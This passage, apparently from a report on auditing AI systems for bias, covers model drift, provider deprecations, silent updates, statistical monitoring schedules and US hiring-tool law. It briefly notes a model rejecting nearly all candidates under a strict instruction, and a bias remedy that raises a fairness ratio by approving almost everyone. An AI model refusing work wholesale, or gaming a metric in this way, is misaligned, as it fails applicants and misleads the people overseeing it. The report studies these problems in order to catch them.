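| Same model, shorter prompt | 81% | 0.86 |
| Different model | 80% | 0.83 |
| Different model, fewer input fields | 74% | 0.95 |

If the employer requires at least 80% accuracy, it should choose the shorter prompt. The last version is fairer by this measure but makes many more mistakes.

The version that scores best needs a second test on new cases, because picking the top score favors versions that scored well by chance. If an employer tries 20 versions that all have a true impact ratio of 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.89.

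Black and colleagues found that lenders' searches for less biased versions of a model vary widely, partly because lenders perceive legal tensions and are unsure about regulation. They noted in June 2026 that the US consumer finance regulator had removed disparate-impact liability from its main lending regulation. That change does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself still imposes this liability. Searching has a legal advantage over adjusting scores by group, because the chosen version applies the same rules to everyone. It is safest before launch, because replacing a system after seeing who passed is riskier. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

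### Testing the whole system again

A remedy for bias may stop working after a small change to the system. Karvonen and Marks gave Meta's company description to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for yes-or-no answers on candidates. All three models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first removed any measurable gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that last test they used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tested the reasoning prompt and later added the stricter standard would be relying on an outdated result.

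A test of a remedy should use the real prompt, documents, cut-off and reviewers, and run the same cases before and after the change. It should also count refusals, errors and the share of each group selected. A remedy can raise the impact ratio by making the model approve almost everybody, and redaction can close a gap in scores while leaving nearly half of the applications without a score.

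## How long a test result holds and how to choose the interval

How long a bias test result stays useful depends on when something important next changes, and the institution controls only some of those changes. It decides when to edit a prompt or a cut-off, but the provider decides when to alter or withdraw the model, and neither fully controls who applies.

### Changes behind the same model name

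Researchers began tracking ChatGPT within months of its launch. *ChatLog* (2023) collected its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what guessing would give. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

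That was not a test of bias, and both models are now old. But GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage tests also widened within three months.

The best recent evidence is *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which reports the results of one bias test repeated over 13 months. Facchini gave each model a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. Each run produced 5,400 answers.

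Only one of the four models tested in September 2025, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini requested the same dated version, which is meant to stay fixed, and used the same prompts. The table shows some of the differences in the amount invested, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university over other universities | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
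| Women over men | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French names over white American names | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine comparisons in the study showed that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005), but there was no detectable change over the five weeks from September to October 2026. The preference for women hardly moved, so a 2025 result for sex would still have been roughly right in 2026, though the result for French names might not have been.

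This is decent evidence of drift, but not strong evidence about any one group. No single change remained significant under the strictest analysis, partly because each ethnic or national group had only six names. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered.

Some newer models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run, so Facchini attributes the fall to instability in the model. A tester should therefore run the first test at least twice, some days apart, to be able to tell whether a different result next year exceeds the model's usual variation.

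### How long providers keep a model

A new model can bring a larger change, and hiring tests suggest that even the direction of a bias can differ between model generations. In Facchini's study, every replacement model still favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,400 more than the others, while its replacement gave them only about €9,400 more. But the gap between the two groups in how often they got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, so a tester who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

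The next table compares several models' lifetimes to a one-year test interval. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent page, Google's changelog and Facchini.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
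| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Due December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Due January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months | 3.5 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |
| Mistral Large 2411 | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 months | 3 months |

Most of these models lasted slightly longer than a year, but institutions rarely adopt a model on the day it comes out. An employer that began using one six months after its release would have had to replace it within a year, unless the model was GPT-4.1 or Mistral Large.

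Gemini 3.7 Flash is the most troubling case because, from 8 October 2026, Google automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of letting them fail. Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" are designed to switch models, and that one did so in January and May 2026. Google's treatment of older models varies, however. It was still serving Gemini 2.5 Flash to existing users in September 2026, 15 months after its release.

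Notice periods can also be shorter than promised. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three for GPT-4.1. Mistral also gave three months despite a six-month policy. Facchini examined the terms of six companies and found that none guaranteed a stable model or notice before a particular model changed.

Replacing a model can also undo a remedy for bias. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so a lender that fine-tuned one to reduce a racial gap has to start again. Providers can also remove settings that testers rely on. The newest version of Anthropic's interface, from October 2026, rejects any request that sets the temperature, so a tester can't use it to repeat an earlier test at temperature zero.

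### Changes that providers do not announce

A provider can change its service without replacing the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to hidden instructions, safety filters, document retrieval and the rules that decide which model handles a request. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, unchanged except for a new safety filter. A new filter could affect bias if it makes the system refuse some groups' applications more often, as Claude 3 Opus did in the mortgage tests.

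Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on how well they disclose such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering was the one described in its safety evaluation. Six had terms of use that could discourage independent testing.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect unannounced changes. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

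1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly, and take the average for each token.
4. Do the same later and calculate the average difference between the two sets.
5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the system has probably changed.

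Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which many companies can host. The rate per service was about 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, another host.

A change of this kind may not affect bias, since new hardware can also cause one, but it is a reason to run a paired test. The method needs a provider that reveals token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, did so. For the other services, an institution can send the same small set of cases every week and compare the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats such checks as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost.

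### Changes made by the institution

Of the changes an institution controls, prompt edits have the best-documented effect on test results, as the mortgage and hiring tests of added instructions showed. A new cut-off can also change the results substantially, even if every score stays the same.

There is less evidence about how new data sources affect bias. None of the studies described here measured bias in a lending, hiring or medical system before and after a change to the documents it retrieves. Changes the institution makes itself are the simplest to manage, because it knows about them in advance and can test first.

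### Changes in the applicants or patients

A result can also go out of date when nobody changes the system. The main evidence comes from conventional predictive models. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then left the models unchanged and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on almost 1.6 million operations.

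The difference in accuracy between women and men grew in all three models. The difference between Black and white patients grew in the pneumonia model but stayed stable in the readmission model. The results also depended on the measure used. In the pneumonia model, calibration became more similar for women and men, but only because it got worse for men.

Davis and colleagues also tried updating the models whenever their overall calibration deteriorated, which happened two to six times per model over the decade. For readmission, this brought the accuracy gap between the sexes almost back to its original size. Updating helped only partly for deaths and had no effect for pneumonia. A hospital that monitors average performance can therefore miss a growing gap between groups, and fixing the average may not close it.

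An unchanged language model could drift in the same way, for example if a recession brings a lender more applicants with irregular incomes. A paired test that reuses last year's cases would not detect this, because those cases do not include the new kinds of applicant.

### Three kinds of schedule

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar: test at a fixed interval | Gradual drift, and changes nobody recorded | Anything that starts after one test, until the next |
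| Triggered: test when something changes | The effect of a known change, before it reaches anybody | Unannounced changes, and changes in who applies |
| Continuous: track live results | Large shifts in outcomes, whatever their cause | Small gaps, small groups, and harm that leaves no countable decision |

If a harmful change is equally likely at any time, a yearly test leaves it unnoticed for six months on average, even if the test never misses anything. Testing whenever something changes can avoid this delay, but only for changes that somebody knows about. Continuous monitoring is faster than a yearly test when there are many decisions to count. It is much slower for measures that depend on outcomes such as loan repayment, which a lender may need a year or more to observe.

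### How many decisions a live test needs

Suppose a lender approves 40% of one group, and the approval rate of another group falls from 40% to 35%. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between approval rates of 40% and 35% takes about 1,470 people per group, if the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A lender with 300 applicants from each group every month would need five months of decisions.

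| Second group's approval rate | People needed per group | Time at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 9,330 | 31 months |
| 35% | 1,470 | 5 months |
| 32% | 560 | 2 months |

Detection takes much longer when a group is small. If the first group has 300 applicants a month and the second has 30, the fall to 35% takes more than two years to detect.

With a paired test, the lender does not have to wait for applicants and can test on the day the model changes, or preferably before. If the two versions of a case get different results in 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap with the same reliability. Showing that the gap differs from the old model's takes roughly twice as many pairs and requires access to both models, so the notice period is the time to do it. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching, and the lender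 can include a set of paired cases in that comparison.

Testing live decisions more often leaves less data for each test. The following table uses the same lender, with 300 applicants per group each month and a gap that jumps from zero to five points. Each test covers all the decisions since the last one and uses the 5% significance level.

| Interval | Chance of detection when the gap lasted the whole interval | Average delay before detection | Chance of a false alarm in a year without bias |
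|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 99% | 11 months | 5% |
| Quarterly | 59% | 5 months | 19% |
| Monthly | 24% | 4 months | 46% |

The yearly test takes 11 months rather than six to detect the gap because it mixes decisions from before and after the change. If the gap opened three months before the test, it would appear as only 1.25 points in the full-year figures. A yearly test should therefore also show results by month and compare the periods before and after each known change.

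Testing quarterly instead of yearly halves the delay. Going from quarterly to monthly saves only about another month and produces many more false alarms.

### Controlling false alarms

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Monitoring several groups increases this further. Every alarm takes staff time to investigate, and people who have seen several false ones may ignore a real one.

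The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.42% for each monthly test. This brings the yearly risk of a false alarm back to about 5%, but the chance of detecting the five-point gap in any one month falls from 24% to less than 6%. On average, the lender would need about 18 months to detect it.

A *sequential test* makes better use of the data because it keeps adding new decisions to the old ones. It suits the months after a launch, for checking whether the new system treats groups differently. Testing the accumulated decisions five times at the ordinary 5% level would give about a 14% chance of a false alarm. A common sequential design keeps the overall chance at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each of the five checks.

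For a system that runs indefinitely, a *control chart* is more practical. It plots results over time and sets a limit beyond which somebody has to investigate. One type, the cumulative sum chart, is good at finding small gaps that persist. For this lender, it could work as follows:

1. Each month, subtract the second group's approval rate from the first group's.
2. Subtract an allowance of 2.5 points, which is half the gap the lender wants to detect.
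3. Add the answer to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Investigate if the total exceeds 12.

In this invented example, a gap opens in month 3:

| Month | Gap (points) | Gap minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

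No single month's gap reaches the nearly 8 points needed for statistical significance, but the total passes 12 in month 7. With 300 people per group each month, the chart takes about five and a half months on average to detect a five-point gap. The chance of a false alarm is about 5% a year, or 10% if the lender runs a second chart for gaps in the other direction. A sudden 20-point gap would usually set off the alarm in the first month.

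The limit of 12 applies only to these numbers. An employer with fewer applicants would have noisier monthly gaps and need a higher limit. The chart is also designed for groups that normally have equal approval rates. If the rates usually differ by three points, the lender should first subtract three points from each monthly gap, and decide separately whether the usual gap is acceptable.

### A sample schedule

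The schedule below is an illustration, not a legal standard. It assumes a lender whose model recommends approvals and interest rates, an employer whose model scores résumés, and a hospital whose model suggests how urgent a case is and summarises charts.

| When | Lender | Employer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the model, prompt, cut-off or documents | 650 paired applications through the old and new systems, comparing approvals, rates and reasons for denial | 650 paired résumés, using the real cut-off | 650 paired cases with expert answers written in advance, and 100 paired chart summaries |
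| Every week | Fixed cases to detect unannounced changes | The same | The same |
| During normal use | Monthly control charts of approvals and rates | A group comparison after every 1,500 applicants per group | Monthly control charts of urgency ratings |
| Every year | Full group comparison, with new paired cases | The same, including small and overlapping groups | The same, plus a check against patients' outcomes |
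| After an alarm | Repeat the paired test within two days, and send affected loans to a person | Repeat the test before rejecting anyone else | Repeat the test, and have staff assess urgency without the model |

The employer repeats its test after a set number of applicants because hiring often comes in bursts. Three thousand graduates may apply in October and almost nobody in December, so a monthly test would have too much data in some months and too little in others. A small employer may never reach 1,500 people per group and would have to rely mostly on paired tests.

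The hospital needs the quickest response because a wrong urgency rating can harm a patient within hours. Staff can check each of the paired chart summaries against a written list of symptoms and test results it must include.

Every institution should keep the test cases, the exact prompt and settings, the answers, and a record of the model version. Facchini could rule out a changed prompt only because the files from 2025 had survived. It also helps to keep some cases unchanged from year to year so that results are comparable, and to replace others so that the test stays relevant to current applicants.

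### What researchers and standards bodies recommend

None of the standards and studies described here sets a numerical test interval for all AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether dates, events or both should determine the frequency. Other open questions are what should trigger a new evaluation and when an organisation can stop.

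ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed. This supports combining scheduled tests with tests triggered by changes. But each organisation sets its own intervals, so a company could follow the standard and still choose one that is too long.

Academic researchers mostly favour repeating tests when specific events occur. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a model's retirement or redirects its name to another model, and argues for continuous checks because some changes come without notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure or a new evaluation when a system's capabilities or components change, or when measurements show a change in its behaviour. In healthcare, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating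 AI-enabled tools* called in 2022 for tests of how fairness changes over time, and for guidance on when a hospital should pause a tool because a fairness gap is growing.

It is still unknown whether testing more often protects more people. None of these studies compared similar institutions that tested at different intervals and counted how many people each schedule saved from a wrong decision. Davis and colleagues checked their models quarterly but did not compare that with yearly checks. Facchini's study comes closest because it measured change over two intervals. In four of its nine comparisons, GPT-4.1's results changed at least four times as much in a year as in five weeks. Because this finding covers one model on one task, it is only weak evidence of how quickly a hospital's or a lender's result will go out of date.

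Institutions could learn more from records they already have. For example, a lender with several years of dated decisions could find the month in which a gap opened, then calculate how soon a monthly, quarterly or yearly test would have detected it and how many applicants it would have affected by then.

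## Yearly audits and other rules for hiring tools

New York City is one of the few places where the law says how often hiring tools must be tested for bias. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a bias audit less than a year old to use certain tools. Colorado also passed a yearly assessment requirement but repealed it before it took effect. In most of the United States, an employer's main legal reason to test is the risk of a lawsuit, which can come at any time.

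### Which tools New York City's law covers

Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses AI, machine learning or statistics to help decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. The employer also has to use that output in one of three ways:

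- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law applies if an employer interviews everyone whom the software scores above 70, but not if a recruiter gives equal weight to the score, a work sample and a cover letter. The employer decides which of these describes its own process, and outsiders can rarely check. A recruiter who is supposed to weigh all three factors may just follow the score.

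A language model that rates or ranks applicants can clearly fall under the law. One that only summarises each résumé in a paragraph probably does not, because the paragraph is not a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. A summary could still prevent a woman from getting an interview if it left out her management experience.

The law covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. Software that searches a résumé database for people to contact is therefore exempt, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). For most employers, the law applies only to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to one.

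### How the audit works

The auditor must be independent and can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but each employer is still responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

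The audit itself has four main steps:

1. **Gather the data.** The auditor normally uses records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. These can come from several employers that use the same tool.
2. **Sort applicants by sex and race.** The auditor may not infer either one, for instance by estimating race from surnames and addresses.
3. **Calculate the rates.** For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, or the share scoring above the median if the tool gives scores.
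4. **Calculate the impact ratios.** The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two.

An employer can rely on other companies' records only if it has also given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from.

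Pooling records makes an audit possible for small employers, but it can hide what happens at any one of them. Suppose a vendor's audit covers 100,000 applicants, and 200 of them applied to one law firm. If the firm's cut-off excludes most women, its 200 applicants will barely change the overall ratio. The city does not require the jobs to be similar, so the firm can use the audit even if the other companies were hiring warehouse staff.

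An employer must stop using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. The city gives the example of an employment agency that started using a tool six months ago, relying on a ten-month-old audit that used test data. The agency has two months to get a new audit. If six months of its own records are not enough, it can combine them with other companies' records or use test data again. An employer with three years of adequate records can't go back to using test data.

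### Publication, notices and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or link to it there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and keep all of this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

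Readers can use the applicant counts to judge how much of a result may be due to chance. In one of the city's examples, Native American women have an impact ratio of 0.789, just below the four-fifths threshold. But the tool selected seven of only 17 such applicants, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses, but a general statement on the employer's website is enough. It must also explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation, though the city's rule does not require employers to offer an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates this provision by describing it as a right to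 opt out.

The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the copy on intro.nyc, a website that tracks city legislation. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool daily for a year could owe about $182,000 to $546,500 if the city pursued every violation.

### What the yearly audit leaves out

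The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone who mentions a disability, and still get perfect ratios.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of the Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of the Hispanic men, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The group of Asian women has just 12 people, so chance could explain much of the gap. But even with a much larger sample, the law would not require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio of 0.33 could help someone suing under them.

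The rule is also unclear about whether a tool that switches to a new language model needs a new audit. If it still counts as the same tool, an audit from January remains valid until the following January, even if the vendor replaces the model in February. Providers often replace their models, so this could affect many employers.

The data can also be older than the audit. The city sets no limit on the age of the records, although the summary should explain any restriction to a particular period. An audit completed in January 2026 could use applications from 2024 and would still be valid in December 2026, when the decisions it was based on would be about two years old.

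None of this had changed by late summer 2026. The city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* showed no amendment on 25 August. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the department plans to write or revise between July 2026 and June 2027, does not include the hiring-tool rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

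### How many employers have posted audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%. Thirteen had posted the required notices. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the law does not cover.

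In a study presented at the FAccT 2025 conference on fairness and accountability, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. About 98% of Fortune 500 companies are thought to use AI in hiring, but many may hire few people in New York or let recruiters make the decisions, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates the problem. Still, it is hard to believe that only about ten of these companies used a covered tool.

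PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* attributes the low numbers to employers' broad discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, and to many employers not recording applicants' race or sex. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. The law may therefore have had an effect that a count of posted audits does not measure, although nobody has shown that it led to fairer treatment of applicants.

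Employers have an incentive not to publish their results, because a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. An employer that decides its tool is not covered publishes nothing and risks a fine only if the city investigates.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged it ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

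The 17 potential violations have not been proven, and a company could have had more than one. The sample included only companies known to have published audits, so the result doesn't cover employers that published none, which were probably more likely to be breaking the law.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few, partly for practical reasons. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. In its guidance, the city also asks people to name the tool when they complain, which is difficult if the employer never disclosed that it used one.

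In June 2025, before the Comptroller's report, the department's commissioner told the City Council that the law was a poor fit for her department. She said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller found that the department had made little use of a city technology office that could help.

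In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to complain, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the number of accepted recommendations, because a better complaints system will still miss employers whose applicants don't know that software rejected them.

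WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department now had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm listed algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A council bill introduced in May, described in *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an office of AI oversight within the department. It was still in committee in June.

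This gives employers more reason to expect an investigation than they had in 2025. However, greater capacity does not guarantee fines, and the department's other priorities include subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices.

### Colorado's repealed assessments

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have gone much further. It covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, healthcare, housing and several other matters. Some banks and healthcare providers could qualify for exemptions. Organisations using such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including discrimination based on age or disability. They would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any intentional and substantial change to the system.

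The law therefore combined a fixed interval with a trigger, which New York's does not. But an impact assessment is not necessarily a bias test. The organisation had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe how it measured and monitored the system's performance. The law did not prescribe a ratio or a sample size, so a company could have written a long assessment based on weak tests.

In return, an organisation that met its duties would have had some legal protection. If the state attorney general accused it of failing to take reasonable care, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

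Supporters argued that people cannot challenge discrimination they don't know about, so the companies using these systems should have to look for it. Opponents, including many technology companies, said the duties were vague and expensive, especially for small firms. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but objected that it regulated results regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate, and urged legislators to revise it. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

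In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case against the state. It objected that the law pushed companies to prevent unequal results while allowing them to discriminate in order to increase diversity.

On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before that law took effect. The new law drops the yearly assessments. From 1 January 2027, organisations will instead have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they will also have to explain the system's role and let the person correct wrong information and ask for human review.

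These rights could help an applicant whom the software rejected because it misread a date on her résumé, but they are much less useful for finding bias. A rejected woman might learn that the system gave her a low score for experience, but not that it gives low scores to women more often than to equally experienced men. Somebody has to compare many decisions to find that out, and the new law no longer requires organisations to do so every year. Individual notices are probably cheaper and clearer than a general duty to prevent discrimination, which is the argument for the change, but they address a different problem.

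### California, Illinois and Connecticut

None of these three states requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools. They differ mainly in how they treat an employer that has tested its tools anyway.

| State | Main rule | Status | Role of bias testing in a discrimination case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Existing employment discrimination law covers automated systems | In force since October 2025 | Evidence for either side |
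| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use it | In force since January 2026, with detailed rules postponed | No special role |
| Connecticut | Employers must tell applicants and employees about the tools | Notices due from October 2027 | Evidence that a court or the state commission may consider |

California's regulations come closest to rewarding regular tests. When an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about it. Not having tested can also count against the employer. A three-year-old test of a model that the vendor has since replaced would therefore be weak evidence, even though the regulations set no deadline for testing. A test that found a serious disparity could hurt an employer that did nothing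 about it.

PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described California's rules in July as increasingly complex for employers that use AI to screen candidates. Separate state privacy regulations also require notices and risk assessments from many large businesses.

In Illinois, an employer violates the state's Human Rights Act if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected traits. Employers have to tell workers that they use AI, but as of 16 June 2026 the state had postponed its draft rules on what the notice must contain. Employers have a good reason to compare results across groups, since they can be liable for a disparity they never looked for, but the law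 sets no deadline for testing and gives no explicit credit for it.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, passed in 2026, requires employers to disclose a tool's name and purpose, the personal data it analyses and where the data come from. The duty applies when the tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Earlier versions would also have made employers explain the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators removed that requirement. Under the final law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Evidence of testing may help an employer defend a claim but does not guarantee success.

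In New York City, too, an employer can complete its audit and fully comply with Local Law 144 but still lose a discrimination case, including one based on the figures it published.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, accusing it of discriminating by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time.

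Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions and its software compares applicants' qualifications with the requirements each employer sets. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the main disparate-impact claims to proceed. She accepted that a software company could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had handed over part of its screening and rejecting of applicants to the company. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

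In May 2025, the judge preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action. This lets people in a similar position be notified of the case and join it, but is not a finding that the software discriminated. The group includes people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its software had not recommended. It could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during that period. Two months later, the judge extended the case to HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company Workday bought in 2024.

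The court issued another ruling in June 2026 and received new motions in November, so the case was still under way more than three years after it began.

New York's yearly audit does not cover age, so it would be of little help to either side on the age claims in the Workday suit. An employer worried about a similar suit would need its own comparison of older and younger applicants. Because the Workday claims go back to 2020, the employer would also need dated results for each version of the tool and records of which version assessed each person.

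The risk of a lawsuit can therefore push companies to test more traits, and more often, than a yearly audit requires. But it can also discourage testing, because a test that finds a disparity may become evidence against the company. DLA Piper suggests that employers review their existing audits with outside lawyers under legal privilege, which can keep the findings from an opponent in court. That review may lead an employer to fix a biased tool, but applicants and researchers would not see the findings.

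## Testing duties without a fixed interval in banks, hospitals and the EU

New York City employers need a new audit of their hiring tools every year. US bank regulators used to ask for a yearly review of every model, but they withdrew that guidance in April 2026. US hospitals must keep checking a tool for discrimination as long as they use it, and the EU's AI Act will impose similar duties from December 2027. Neither the hospital rule nor the Act sets a fixed interval between tests.

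### The yearly review of bank models

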